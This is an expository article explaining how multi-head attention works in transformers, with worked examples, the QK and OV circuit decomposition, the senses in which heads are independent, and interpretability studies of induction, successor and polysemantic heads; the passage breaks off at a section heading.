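# Attention heads as independent information channels: what multi-head attention reveals about a model's computation

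## How multi-head attention works

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence, usually text, and computes a vector (a list of numbers) for each position in it. Nearly all current large language models are transformers. Most operations in a transformer act on each position separately. Only attention moves information from one position to another, so the vector for a pronoun, for example, can include information about the noun it stands for. In multi-head attention, each layer does this several times in parallel, using units called attention heads.

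*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced multi-head attention in a system for machine translation. It also included pictures of what some heads did with English sentences, and suggested that attention "could yield more interpretable models" as a side benefit. That hope is understandable because each head produces a table of numbers, one for each pair of positions in the text, that looks like a record of which parts of the text the model used.

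Attention heads later became a starting point for mechanistic interpretability, which tries to recover a network's algorithm from its internal numbers. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) built their analysis around attention, partly because they had made much less progress with the other layers. Safety was one of their motives, because developers keep discovering behaviour in trained models that nobody had noticed, and someone who understood the computation might find it earlier.

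### From text to the residual stream

A tokeniser first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (about 50,000 entries in the models that Elhage and colleagues studied). The name "Ralph" may be a single token when it follows a space, but two tokens, "R" and "alph", at the start of a paragraph. The model then looks up each token in a table of learned vectors, called embeddings. Some models add a second vector for the token's position to its embedding, while others include position information later, inside the attention heads.

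From here on, each position has its own running vector. Every layer computes something from it and adds the result back, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Elhage and colleagues call this vector the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and all layers pass information through it. Its length, d_model, was 512 in the 2017 translation model and can reach tens of thousands in large models.

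Attention layers alternate with feed-forward layers (often called "MLP layers", for multilayer perceptron), which transform each position's vector separately. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, point out that attention is the only component that takes in information from other positions. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by an unembedding matrix to get one number for each vocabulary entry, then converts these numbers into probabilities for the next token. To generate text, software picks a token using those probabilities, appends it to the input and runs the model again.

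Jurafsky and Martin note that the residual stream represents the current token in the lower layers and usually the next token in the highest layers. The input token at a position is therefore only a rough guide to what the vector there contains.

### What one head computes

Take a text of n tokens and stack their residual vectors as the rows of a matrix X, with n rows and d_model columns. (Current models rescale each vector before the attention layer reads it; the formulas below leave that step out.) A head has four matrices of learned parameters. Three of them, W_Q, W_K and W_V, have d_model rows and d_head columns, and turn each residual vector into a much shorter one:

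Q = X W_Q,  K = X W_K,  V = X W_V

Row i of Q is the query of position i, and represents that position as a receiver of information. Row j of K is the key of position j, which represents it as a possible source. Row j of V is its value, the vector that actually moves if position j gets any weight. The head compares every query with every key:

A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_head)

Kᵀ is K with its rows and columns swapped, so the entry of QKᵀ in row i and column j is the dot product of query i and key j, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. Dividing this by √d_head gives the attention score. For each row, the softmax raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides the results by their total, which gives positive numbers that sum to 1. The numbers in row i are the attention weights of position i, and the full n-by-n table A is the head's attention map. Adding the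 same amount to every score in a row multiplies all the exponentials by the same factor, which cancels out in the division, so the weights depend only on the differences between scores.

The factor √d_head is meant to help training. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that when queries and keys have many entries, their dot products grow so large that the softmax's gradients, the signals from which a network learns, almost vanish. If the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d_head, and dividing by √d_head brings the variance back to 1.

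What remains is to move the information:

head output = A V W_O

Row i of AV is the sum of the value vectors, weighted by position i's attention weights. The fourth matrix, W_O, has d_head rows and d_model columns. It maps this sum back to the length of the residual stream, and the model adds the result to the stream. W_Q and W_K therefore determine where a head attends, while W_V and W_O determine what it moves. Engineers also call the learned matrices "weights", but those stay fixed after training, whereas the model computes new attention weights for every text. "Parameters" is therefore the safer word for the learned numbers.

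A layer runs all its heads on the same X and adds up their outputs. The 2017 model had eight heads per layer with d_head = 64, which together used about as much computation as one full-size head. Its designers split attention because a single head has only one set of weights per position, and must average everything it gathers in those proportions. Vaswani and colleagues tested the split while holding computation constant. On BLEU, which measures how closely a machine translation matches human ones, one head scored 24.9, eight and sixteen heads both scored a modestly higher 25.8, and thirty-two heads scored 25.4. Singh (2026) notes in *Not All Attention Is Equal*, a survey of attention mechanisms, that some newer models share keys and values across heads to save memory, which slightly reduces quality. Each head in these models still has its own queries, and so its own map.

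### Two heads on three tokens

This example uses the text "Anna says she", with one token per word and a residual stream of only four entries. The invented vectors are (2, 0, 0, 1) for "Anna", (0, 1, 2, 2) for "says" and (1, 0, 1, 1) for "she". The layer has two heads, each with d_head = 2. To keep the arithmetic short, the query, key and value matrices of head 1 all copy the first two entries of a vector, and those of head 2 copy the last two. In a trained model, these matrices mix all the entries, and a position's query, key and value differ from one another.

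In head 1, the query for "she" is (1, 0) and the three keys are (2, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0), so the dot products are 2, 0 and 1. Dividing these by √2 gives scores of 1.41, 0 and 0.71. Raising e to these scores gives 4.11, 1 and 2.03, which add up to 7.14. Dividing each by this total gives attention weights of 0.58, 0.14 and 0.28.

In head 2 the query of "she" is (1, 1) and the keys are (0, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 1). The dot products are 1, 4 and 2, the scores 0.71, 2.83 and 1.41, and the weights come to 0.09, 0.73 and 0.18. From the same vectors, then, "she" attends mostly to "Anna" in head 1 and mostly to "says" in head 2. The same procedure for the other two tokens completes both maps:

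| Attending token | Head 1: Anna | Head 1: says | Head 1: she | Head 2: Anna | Head 2: says | Head 2: she |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| says | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0 |
| she | 0.58 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.73 | 0.18 |

For "she", the weighted sum of values in head 1 is 0.58 × (2, 0) + 0.14 × (0, 1) + 0.28 × (1, 0), or about (1.4, 0.1). In head 2 it is about (1.6, 1.7). Suppose W_O in each head puts the two numbers back in the entries they came from. The layer then adds (1.4, 0.1, 1.6, 1.7) to the residual vector of "she", which becomes (2.4, 0.1, 2.6, 2.7). That vector contains information from all three positions, and a head in a later layer that attends to "she" will use this combined information.

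### Why a decoder attends only to earlier positions

The formula for A does not produce the zeros in the table. In head 1, the query of "Anna" and the key of "she" have a dot product of 2, and the softmax alone would put 0.19 of the weight of "Anna" on "she". Encoders such as BERT, an older family of models for analysing text, allow this because every position can attend to the positions before and after it.

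A decoder, the kind of transformer behind today's chatbots, has to predict each token from the ones before it. In training it does so at all positions in a single pass, predicting "says" from "Anna" and "she" from "Anna says". If the position of "Anna" could draw on the vector at "says", the answer would already be in the input, and the model could score well by copying. The remedy is a mask, a matrix M that the head adds to the scores:

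A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_head + M)

The entry of M in row i and column j is 0 when j ≤ i and minus infinity when j > i. Since e to the power of minus infinity is 0, later positions get a weight of exactly zero.

The causal mask produces some patterns in attention maps regardless of what a head has learned. The first row of a decoder's attention map is always a 1 followed by zeros, because the first token can attend only to itself. The mask may also hide later words that a human reader would use to interpret a token. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, a chicken did not cross the road because "it" was too tired, or too wide. The last word determines whether "it" means the chicken or the road, but a decoder processing "it" has not seen that word yet, and in their illustration "it" gives high weight to both nouns.

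### What a running model makes visible

Someone with a copy of a model can read every quantity in these formulas. The parameters are stored in a file, and while the model processes a text, software can save the exact values of the residual vectors, queries, keys, values, scores, attention weights and each head's output.

Attention weights stand out among these because each one is labeled with a pair of words. The 0.58 in the example belongs to "she" and "Anna", and anyone can judge whether that link makes sense. The entries of a residual vector have no such labels. Elhage and colleagues observe that rotating the residual stream, along with all the matrices that interact with it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged, so the seventeenth number in a residual vector has no meaning of its own.

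A heat map is an attention map in colour. In the usual layout, each row is an attending token, each column is a token it attends to, and a darker cell means a larger weight. Each heat map covers one head and one text. According to Singh, a model with 70 billion parameters has thousands of heads, so any published figure shows only a selection. Vaswani and colleagues chose, among others, two heads in the fifth of six layers whose weights for the word "its" were very sharp, and described them as "apparently involved" in working out what the pronoun refers to. They were right to be cautious, because a heat map shows the weights without the values they multiply, and a large weight on a small value has very little effect on the head's output.

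Researchers therefore also intervene on the computation. In ablation, they remove or neutralise a component, for instance by setting its output to zero, and measure how the model's output changes. In an example from the course slides *NLP1 Intro to Interpretability 2025* (2025), zeroing one component cuts the probability of a particular next token from 0.40 to 0.15. Because a component may never output zero in normal use, researchers also use activation patching, which substitutes a more realistic value. They run the model on two slightly different texts and then, in a third run, insert a component's output from one text into the computation on the other.

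Each patch requires a run of the model. Gradient-based importance is an estimate that takes less computation. It uses calculus to find how fast the output would change with a small change in each internal number. Elhage and colleagues point out that it can mislead when a head attends very firmly to one position. The gradient through the attention weight is then small. In head 2 above, "says" puts 0.99 of its weight on itself, and that weight changes at a rate of only 0.014 per unit of its attention score. In head 1, where "she" puts 0.58 of its weight on "Anna", the rate is 0.24.

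Other work studies a model's internal vectors. A feature is a direction in these vectors that represents one recognisable property, such as the text being in French. Sparse autoencoders are small auxiliary networks that search for features by learning to rebuild each vector as a sum of a few directions from a large set.

Many experiments use the individual head as the unit of analysis. *Weight Patching* (2026), for example, treats each head's output as a separate update to the residual stream and intervenes on it individually. This is possible because the head outputs are added together. But that does not show whether each head does a distinct job that can be understood by itself, or whether an attention weight of 0.58 on "Anna" means that "Anna" had much influence on the next word.

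## In what sense attention heads are independent

The case for studying heads one at a time comes largely from Elhage and colleagues, who treat an attention layer as a set of "completely independent" heads whose outputs add up. Their argument has four premises:

1. The heads in a layer run in parallel. All of them start from the same residual vectors, and none uses what another head in that layer has just computed.
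2. The layer's output is the sum of the heads' separate outputs.
3. Within a head, where it attends is separable from what it moves.
4. Each head reads from and writes to a small part of the residual stream, so two heads can operate without touching the same directions.

They conclude that researchers can expand a small model's computation into a sum of terms that "can be reasoned about independently". The first three premises follow from the formulas for attention, while the fourth is only a claim about what heads can do. How widely the conclusion applies depends on what "independent" means, and the word has at least four senses here.

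### Why concatenating heads equals adding them

The formula in the previous section gives each head its own output matrix and adds the results. Vaswani and colleagues instead place the heads' results side by side in a long row and multiply that row by a single large matrix. Software often does the same because one large multiplication runs faster than many small ones.

Both versions give the same numbers. Let r₁, r₂, … r_H be the weighted sums of values that the H heads compute for one position, each with d_head entries. The large matrix has H × d_head rows, and cutting it into blocks of d_head rows gives one block per head:

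[r₁ r₂ … r_H] W_O = r₁ W_O¹ + r₂ W_O² + … + r_H W_O^H

Each entry on the left-hand side is a sum of products, one for every entry of the long row. The first d_head products involve only head 1 and its block, the next d_head involve only head 2 and its block, and so on. Grouping the products by head gives the right-hand side. For "she" in the earlier example, the two heads' results were (1.4, 0.1) and (1.6, 1.7). Concatenating them gives (1.4, 0.1, 1.6, 1.7), which is also the sum of (1.4, 0.1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1.6, 1.7).

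### The QK and OV circuits

Writing out the queries, keys and values in the formula for one head gives

head output = softmax(X W_Q W_Kᵀ Xᵀ / √d_head) X W_V W_O

W_Q appears only next to W_K, and W_V only next to W_O, so the head's behavior depends only on two products, W_QK = W_Q W_Kᵀ and W_OV = W_V W_O. (Elhage and colleagues treat vectors as columns, so in their notation these are W_Qᵀ W_K and W_O W_V.) W_QK governs the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends. W_OV governs the OV circuit, which determines what the head adds to the residual stream if it attends to a given position.

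If a one-layer model's task is to output the largest number in a list, its QK circuit has to give larger numbers higher attention scores, and its OV circuit has to make the model output whichever number the head attends to. Either circuit could work while the other failed.

Elhage and colleagues support the separation with a thought experiment in which a researcher runs a model once, records every attention map, then runs the model again with those maps fixed. If the model has only attention layers, and ignoring normalisation, the second run's output is a linear function of the input tokens, so the researcher can study the OV side with ordinary matrix algebra.

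Many current models use rotary position embedding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their place in the text. *Tucker Attention* (Klein, Kusch and colleagues, 2026) writes this as a rotation between W_Q and W_Kᵀ that depends on the distance between the two positions. A head therefore has a different QK matrix for each distance, but its OV matrix stays the same.

### A one-layer model as a sum of paths

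These two results allow what Elhage and colleagues call path expansion. Take a model with one attention layer, no feed-forward layers and no normalisation. Let T be a table with one row per position and one column per vocabulary entry, with a 1 marking the token at each position. With W_E as the embedding matrix and W_U as the unembedding matrix, the model's scores for the next token, called logits, are

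logits = T W_E W_U + Σ_h A^h T (W_E W_OV^h W_U)

where A^h is the attention map of head h and the sum runs over all heads. A layer with 12 heads gives 13 terms, each a complete path from input tokens to logits.

The first term skips the attention layer and depends only on the current token, so it can capture at most which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". In each of the other terms, the product in brackets is a table showing how much the head's attention to each possible source token raises or lowers the logit of each possible next token. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that table has 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compare their understanding of such a model to knowing how to query a large database, because the procedure is clear but nobody could keep the contents in mind.

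The expansion also explains a kind of error. A head's effect on a next token is the attention weight from the current token to the source, multiplied by the table entry for the source and the next token. Neither factor depends on all three tokens. Suppose one head learns both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". It has to attend to "keep" from both "in" and "at", and attending to "keep" has to make both "mind" and "bay" more likely. It therefore also makes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues often found errors like this in their one-layer models. The separation between the two circuits is convenient for researchers, but it limits what one head can express.

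### How much room heads have

The fourth premise concerns directions in the residual stream. W_V turns a vector of d_model entries into one of d_head entries, so a head's values depend on at most d_head independent directions. The head's output also spans at most d_head directions, and *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) calls it "rank-d_h". Elhage and colleagues say that d_head is typically between 1/10 and 1/100 of d_model, and infer that heads can easily write to entirely separate directions.

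Two heads can use separate directions in the residual stream, but all the heads in a model often cannot. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI language model that researchers often study, has 12 layers of 12 heads, with d_head = 64 and d_model = 768. The heads in one layer could divide the stream among themselves, but they would use all of it, since 12 × 64 = 768. All 144 heads would need 9,216 separate directions, twelve times as many as the stream has, and the feed-forward layers also write to it.

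Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, measured the overlaps between attention heads in GPT-2 small. Their measure is 0 when two heads' directions are all perpendicular and 64 when the heads use exactly the same directions. Random subspaces of this size average about 5.3. Comparing the same kind of matrix across heads, such as queries with queries, gave overlaps that differed clearly from the random pattern. Pairs of heads that earlier research had placed in the same functional class also tended to overlap more than other pairs. The measure uses only the stored parameters and ignores normalisation, so it shows which directions heads could share rather than what they share on a given text.

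Other results also suggest that heads are only partly separate. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) found weak evidence that heads read from distinct subspaces and write to slightly less distinct ones. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) found that five heads that all write information about a token's position used a few heavily shared directions along with private ones. Removing the position directions from these heads' outputs raised the model's prediction error 38 times as much as control ablations did, so the model was using this partly shared signal.

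### Four senses of independence

| Sense | What it asserts |
|---|---|
| In the algebra | The layer's output is a sum with one term per head, and no term contains another head's output from the same layer. |
| In the parameters | No learned number belongs to more than one head. |
| In causal effect | Changing one head has the same effect on the model's output whatever the other heads do. |
| In function | Each head does a job that a person can describe and test without mentioning the other heads. |

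The derivation proves only that the heads are algebraically independent. It doesn't depend on the values in the matrices, so it holds even for an untrained model with random weights, whose heads have no particular function. It also holds for two heads with identical matrices, which do the same thing, and for two heads that share a key matrix. The derivation ends at the layer's output, so it doesn't cover what later layers do with the sum. Some later layers contain heads that use the output of earlier heads, which researchers call composition.

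Causal independence matters most for experiments, because ablation measures effects. It can fail even when the heads' outputs add exactly. Suppose head A writes +3 and head B writes −2 to the same direction of the residual stream, and nothing else writes there. A later unit takes the total x as input and computes max(0, x − 2), which is zero unless x exceeds 2.

| Heads running | x | Output of the later unit |
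|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 3 | 1 |
| B only | −2 | 0 |
| A and B | 1 | 0 |

Head A alone raises the unit's output by 1, and head B alone leaves it at 0. Together they give 0, not the 1 they would give if their effects added. An experimenter who ablates A in the full model sees no change and might conclude that A does nothing. Ablating B raises the output from 0 to 1, but only because A is active. Each head's effect therefore depends on what the other is doing.

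Feed-forward layers consist of units much like this one. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) writes a transformer's final vector as the sum of the input embedding, all the head outputs and all the feed-forward outputs. The sum is exact, but each feed-forward output depends on the heads before it. In the paper's words, these layers "mix outputs from multiple heads by design". Elhage and colleagues left feed-forward layers out of most of their analysis and acknowledged this as a limitation, since they hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

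Even without feed-forward layers, the heads' effects add in the logits but not in the probabilities. For example, if the only two candidate next tokens have equal logits, each has a probability of 0.5. If two heads each add 2 to the first token's logit, one head alone raises that token's probability to 0.88, and both together raise it to 0.98. Measured by probability, whichever head an experimenter adds second seems to matter much less.

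### Normalisation and joint training

The formulas so far leave out layer normalisation, which rescales residual vectors before each layer. It subtracts the average of each vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and offset. Elhage and colleagues show that every step except the division is a fixed operation that they can absorb into neighbouring matrices. The divisor depends on the whole vector, and therefore on every head that has written to it.

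Suppose head A writes a vector of length 3 to the residual stream, head B writes one of length 4 in a perpendicular direction, and the model scales the sum to length 1. If A writes alone, the next layer reads 1 along A's direction. If both write, the sum has length 5 and the next layer reads 3/5, or 0.6. B has weakened A's signal without writing anything in A's direction, so heads that write to separate subspaces can still affect each other's signals. In a large model, one head usually supplies a small part of a long vector, so the change should be slight. Elhage and colleagues treat this scaling as a variable weighting of the paths through the model, and concede that it makes paths through different layers hard to compare.

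Training also makes heads depend on each other in another way. It adjusts them all together to reduce a single measure of error, so what one head learns depends on what the others already do. Elhage and colleagues give the example of a head that puts no weight on a token because another head attends to that token and performs the same role. Someone who studied only the first head would see that it ignores the token but not why. Later components can also compensate for a head that an experimenter removes, which researchers call self-repair.

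Klein and colleagues found signs that heads share structure in their learned weights. They stacked the QK matrices of all the heads in a GPT-2 layer and found that a smaller set of matrices could approximate the stack. They then trained a version of GPT-2 from scratch in which each of the 12 heads in a layer had to build its QK matrix by mixing eight shared ones, with similar limits elsewhere in the layer. Its attention layers needed 16 megabytes of parameters instead of 57, and its prediction error rose only from 2.861 to 2.868. Performance dropped more noticeably on two other text collections, where average perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) rose from 27.1 to 30.8. So GPT-2 can do nearly as well when its heads are much less free to differ.

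### Heads that share keys and values

Sharing keys and values across heads saves memory because a model generating text has to store the keys and values of all earlier tokens. In multi-query attention, all heads in a layer share one set of keys and values. In grouped-query attention, which *GQA* (2023) introduced, each group of heads shares one set. Among the models in *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025), some have 28 query heads per layer sharing 4 sets of keys and values, and another has 32 sharing 8.

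DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention compresses each token's residual vector into one shorter vector that all heads share. Each head then uses its own matrices to turn that vector into keys and values. In the version that *NVFP4-MLA* (2026) describes, the compressed vector has 512 entries, and the heads also share a 64-entry key for position. *Low-Rank Key Value Attention* (2026) proposes a compromise in which heads share full key and value matrices and each head adds a small correction of its own. Heads' parameters can therefore be independent to different degrees.

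The algebra still holds after all these changes, since each head keeps its own queries, attention map and block of the output matrix. The fourth premise holds less well, because heads in one group compute their keys and values from exactly the same directions and so cannot read from separate ones. A layer with 28 query heads and 4 key-value pairs can draw its values from only a seventh as many directions as 28 separate heads could.

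Sharing keys and values also changes what an ablation removes. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, compared three Pythia models, which have separate keys and values for each head, with three Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention. The tasks were to supply the recipient's name at the end of a sentence in which one of two named people gives something to the other, to continue a repeated random sequence, and to recall facts. Venkatesh removed heads in order of importance until a model had lost 80% of its performance. This took one to six removals in the Qwen models. In the Pythia models it took two to five on the name task, but 22 and 28 on repeated sequences (the smallest model could not do that task) and up to 135 on facts.

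Venkatesh concludes that grouped-query attention concentrates computation in very few heads. Part of the gap may arise simply because zeroing one shared value in these Qwen models affects six or seven query heads at once. In the two larger Qwen models, the critical head for both names and facts was in the first attention layer, while the control ablations were in other layers, so the result could reflect general damage to early processing. Venkatesh also points out that the two families differ in training data, tokeniser and training recipe, and that only matched models with and without sharing could isolate the cause.

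There is less evidence on latent attention. S, Sojitra and Chauhan (2026), in *Through the Bottleneck*, trained a 24-layer latent-attention model with 114 million parameters and looked for induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to the token that followed it. All five they detected were in layer 12, whereas earlier work on standard attention found them in several layers. They suggest that the shared vector causes this clustering. But they did not train a matching model with standard attention, and they describe their findings as an initial data point.

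### Why layers have many heads

Vaswani and colleagues split attention into heads so that one position could gather different information from several places at once. Adler (2025), in *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention*, gives a reason for using multiple heads that applies even when each position needs to attend to only one other position.

Suppose a layer has to learn a fixed partner for each of m items, and then pick out an item's partner whenever both appear in a text. If m is larger than d_model, the items' vectors cannot all be perpendicular, so each vector partly resembles many others. Adler asks what total width the layer's keys must have for the layer to find the right partners despite this interference. The total, D_K, is the number of heads times the width of each head's keys, d_k.

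Adler's construction gives each item a random signature, a list of d_k entries that are each +1 or −1. An item's key is its own signature, and its query is its partner's signature. A correct match then scores d_k, while a wrong match scores around √d_k or less, because the random signs mostly cancel. The overlap between item vectors adds noise to these scores. If one head handles B items, the noise grows roughly as

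(B / d_model) × √(d_k log m)

A head that handles B items needs a width proportional to (B / d_model)² log m to keep the noise in its scores below a fixed fraction of the correct score d_k. A single head handles all m items, so the total key width D_K must be proportional to (m / d_model)² log m. With m / d_model heads, each handles only d_model items and needs a width proportional to log m, so D_K is proportional to (m / d_model) log m. If there are eight times as many items as dimensions, one head needs about eight times the total key width of eight small heads, leaving constants aside.

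The advantage depends on keeping the heads' scores separate. In this version of the model, the layer uses the highest score any head assigns to a pair. If it added the scores instead, the heads would behave as one wide head, because q₁·k₁ + q₂·k₂ is the dot product of the concatenated queries and keys. In a real layer, each head has its own softmax. Adler shows that the advantage persists there, though the construction then needs a total key width larger by another factor of log m.

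Adler's experiments broadly follow the theory. With 64 to 512 items and vectors of 16 to 64 entries, the smallest D_K that worked was close to 1.19 × m log m / d_model, and the best number of heads rose roughly with m / d_model. A more realistic test used a full transformer layer, 6,144 tokens and GPT-2's embeddings. The layer had to recall a token's partner, find the one place in the prompt where that partner appeared, and output the token paired with it there. With several heads, accuracy approached 100% once D_K reached 512. With one head and a D_K of 256 or more, many training runs failed completely and the others stalled near 81%. Eight heads with keys of width 8 did worse than fewer, wider heads, so splitting too finely also hurt.

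These results cover single layers, and the proof that one head needs more resources applies only to designs that use Adler's kind of signature. Still, the explanation fits Adler's interpretation of multi-query attention, in which heads share keys and the loss of quality comes from a loss of key capacity. In the construction, each head handles an arbitrary block of unrelated items, so a layer could need all its heads even if nobody could identify a meaningful job for any of them.

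## Whether each head does one job

Whether trained heads have recognisable jobs is an empirical question, and early searches found some heads that looked designed for a task.

### The case for specialised heads

Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, examined the 144 attention heads in BERT's base version. BERT learned mainly by filling in hidden words, and nobody taught it grammar. For each word, the researchers took the other word that received the most attention from it as the head's prediction. They compared these predictions with grammatical relations that annotators had marked in Wall Street Journal articles, and with a baseline that always picks the word at a fixed distance, such as the next word.

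| Relation | Best head (layer-head) | Accuracy (%) | Baseline (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun | 8-11 | 94.3 | 51.7 |
| Direct object and verb | 8-10 | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| Possessive and noun | 7-6 | 80.5 | 47.7 |
| Preposition and its object | 9-6 | 76.3 | 34.6 |
| Subject and verb | 8-2 | 58.5 | 45.5 |
| Parts of a compound noun | 4-10 | 70.4 | 70.2 |
| All relations together | 7-6 | 34.5 | 26.3 |

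Another head, 5-4, linked a mention of something to an earlier mention of the same thing 65% of the time, close to a rule-based system's 69%. Some heads specialized in particular grammatical relations, but none was good at grammar in general. Htut, Phang and Bordia (2019) came to the same conclusion about BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*

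These accuracies show that when a relation is present, some head attends along it. They don't show what that head does with other words, what information it moves, or whether the model uses the result. One head can also be the most accurate for several relations, as head 4-10 was for compound nouns, adjectives and two kinds of auxiliary verb. It might be doing four jobs or only one, since all four kinds of word often come just before the word they belong to.

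Induction heads have a clearer job, which is to continue repeated sequences. With help from an earlier head, they attend to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence, and make that token more likely to come next. *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) shows an example from Qwen 3.5 0.8B, a small model with 192 heads. In a passage that repeats the species name "Glenea anticepunctata", the head attends from each token of the name to the token that came next in the previous copy. Lin and Chanin found this head by ranking heads by induction score, the average attention a head gives to the token that literal repetition would predict.

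*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) defined induction heads by a narrow copying behaviour, then argued that they also contribute to a model's general ability to learn from its context. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) tested this by removing the 1% and 3% of heads that best matched repeated tokens. It concluded that induction heads are essential when a model learns a task from a few examples in its prompt, and that they work through a "fuzzy" form of matching and copying.

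Induction heads also differ among themselves. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) distinguished heads that copy single tokens from heads that copy whole words. They patched each head's output at the position just before a multi-token name and measured the probability of the name's second token, because a head that raises this probability is probably carrying the whole name. They then ablated each group in Llama-2-7B by replacing the heads' outputs with averages. Ablating the word-copying heads made the model worse at translating lists of words and at giving synonyms and antonyms, but it could still copy text exactly. The model could still translate without the token-copying heads, but it could no longer copy nonsense. When 32 of these heads were ablated, it paraphrased a sentence that it should have repeated.

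This is good evidence that the two groups of heads do different jobs, although individual heads don't divide as cleanly. One of the strongest token-copying heads also attended to the ends of words, and Feucht and colleagues suggest that some heads may just copy the next "thing", whether a token or a word. In a fourth model, Pythia-6.9B, the effects of removing token-copying heads were less clear.

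Successor heads are a third kind of specialist. Given an item in a series, such as "Monday", they promote the next one, "Tuesday". *Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023) identified them by sending a token's embedding through the model's first feed-forward layer, then through the head's OV matrix and the unembedding matrix. A head passed the test for a token if the next item in the series got a higher logit than any other item in it. It counted as a successor head if it passed for more than half of the tokens in eight kinds of series, including numbers up to 200, days, months and letters. The paper found such heads in models with between 31 million and 12 billion parameters, from the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 families. The heads rely partly on features that unrelated series share. For example, "2", "32" and "February" share a feature because each one's position in its series is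 a number ending in 2.

This test covers only the OV circuit, and only on tokens that belong to an ordered series. A head could pass it and still do something else on most inputs. Gould and colleagues call successor heads polysemantic, meaning that one head carries out several unrelated behaviours, and describe some of the behaviours besides succession.

### Three heads on ordinary text

The studies of induction and successor heads started with a behaviour and looked for heads that showed it. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) starts with a head and examines what it does. Its tool, which Anthropic released in May 2026, shows where a given head is active across a broad sample of text. For any pair of positions, the tool also splits the attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one at the attending position and one at the attended position. It splits what the head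 moves in the same way, pairing features at the attended position with features in the output. The case studies come from Claude Haiku 3.5.

One induction head can match by rhyme. In a poem, it attended from the last token of "gleam" to the line break after "dream". "Gleam" had not appeared before, so literal induction could not explain this. In the QK circuit, the strongest pair of features represented an "-ea" sound at the end of a line and a line break after an "ee" sound. The inexact matching affected only where the head attended. As in any induction head, the OV circuit promoted the attended token, a line break, as the next token.

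The head also performed literal induction in the same text, attending from the second half of "I'm" to the token that had followed an earlier "I'm". In terms of features, both behaviours follow one rule, which is to find an earlier match and copy what came after it. A description in terms of tokens would list them separately. Luger and colleagues found other induction heads that matched words across languages, opposites, the first items of two lists, and "aunt" with "uncle".

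The second head came from research on line breaks. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) had studied how the same model keeps to a fixed line width, a task that requires it to keep track of characters although it receives only tokens. One early-layer head helps by attending from a line break to the previous one, from which it computes the width of the line. On ordinary text, Luger and colleagues found that this line-width head also did two other things:

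- It links split years. The tokeniser turns 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attends from "776" to "1".
- It links split words. "Interpretability" becomes "interpret" and "ability", and the head attends from the second piece to the first.

The head might process patterns in the same way even if they look different to a person. To check, Luger and colleagues collected the head's queries, keys and outputs for the token pairs where it was most active, then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The three behaviours formed separate clusters in the queries, the keys and the outputs. The researchers treat this as a source of hypotheses rather than proof, because vectors can differ in ways that don't affect the attention score. But the clusters matched the token patterns, and few of the examples they looked at fell outside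 the three behaviours, so they are fairly confident that the head is polysemantic.

A name for a head's behaviour can still fail to predict when the head will show it. For split years, the feature pairs were "the current token is 1" and the year's three-digit ending, which suggested that the head handles every year from 1000 to 1999. When the researchers tested successive years in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. Neither the attention maps nor the feature pairs had shown this limit.

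A polysemantic head can separate its behaviours more easily than a single feed-forward unit can. A feed-forward unit always writes along the same direction, so if it responds to both years and line breaks, later layers need other units to distinguish them. A head's output can span up to d_head directions, so the head can write information about years in some directions and about line widths in others. Luger and colleagues have not determined whether the line-width head does this alone or shares its behaviours with other heads.

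The third head attends to the correct option in multiple-choice questions and copies its label. A post on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread used the name "answer selection head" for any head with "at least one mechanism" of this kind, so a head with that name may also do other things. On ordinary text, none of the examples that activated the head most were multiple-choice questions. Such questions are rare, so a model would gain little from a head that handled only them.

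It was hard to tell from the attention maps what the head did instead, and its queries, keys and outputs formed one continuous cloud without clusters. The feature pairs were more informative. When the head processed a sentiment-classification prompt or a dialogue between two speakers, the OV circuit again copied whatever was at the attended position. The QK circuit matched content the model had marked as relevant with a position where the model was about to produce such content.

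The features were different each time, so the head might have many behaviours with a similar structure. To investigate, Luger and colleagues passed the "correct answer" feature through the head's key matrix and looked for other features nearby. The closest were features that mark content as relevant in other ways. These features are almost perpendicular to one another in the residual stream, so the head brings them together. By contrast, the closest features for the line-width head's year-linking behaviour were all about years. The researchers' best guess is that the answer-selection head has one general job, but they had analysed only a handful of examples and were not fully convinced.

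### Why narrow prompts mislead

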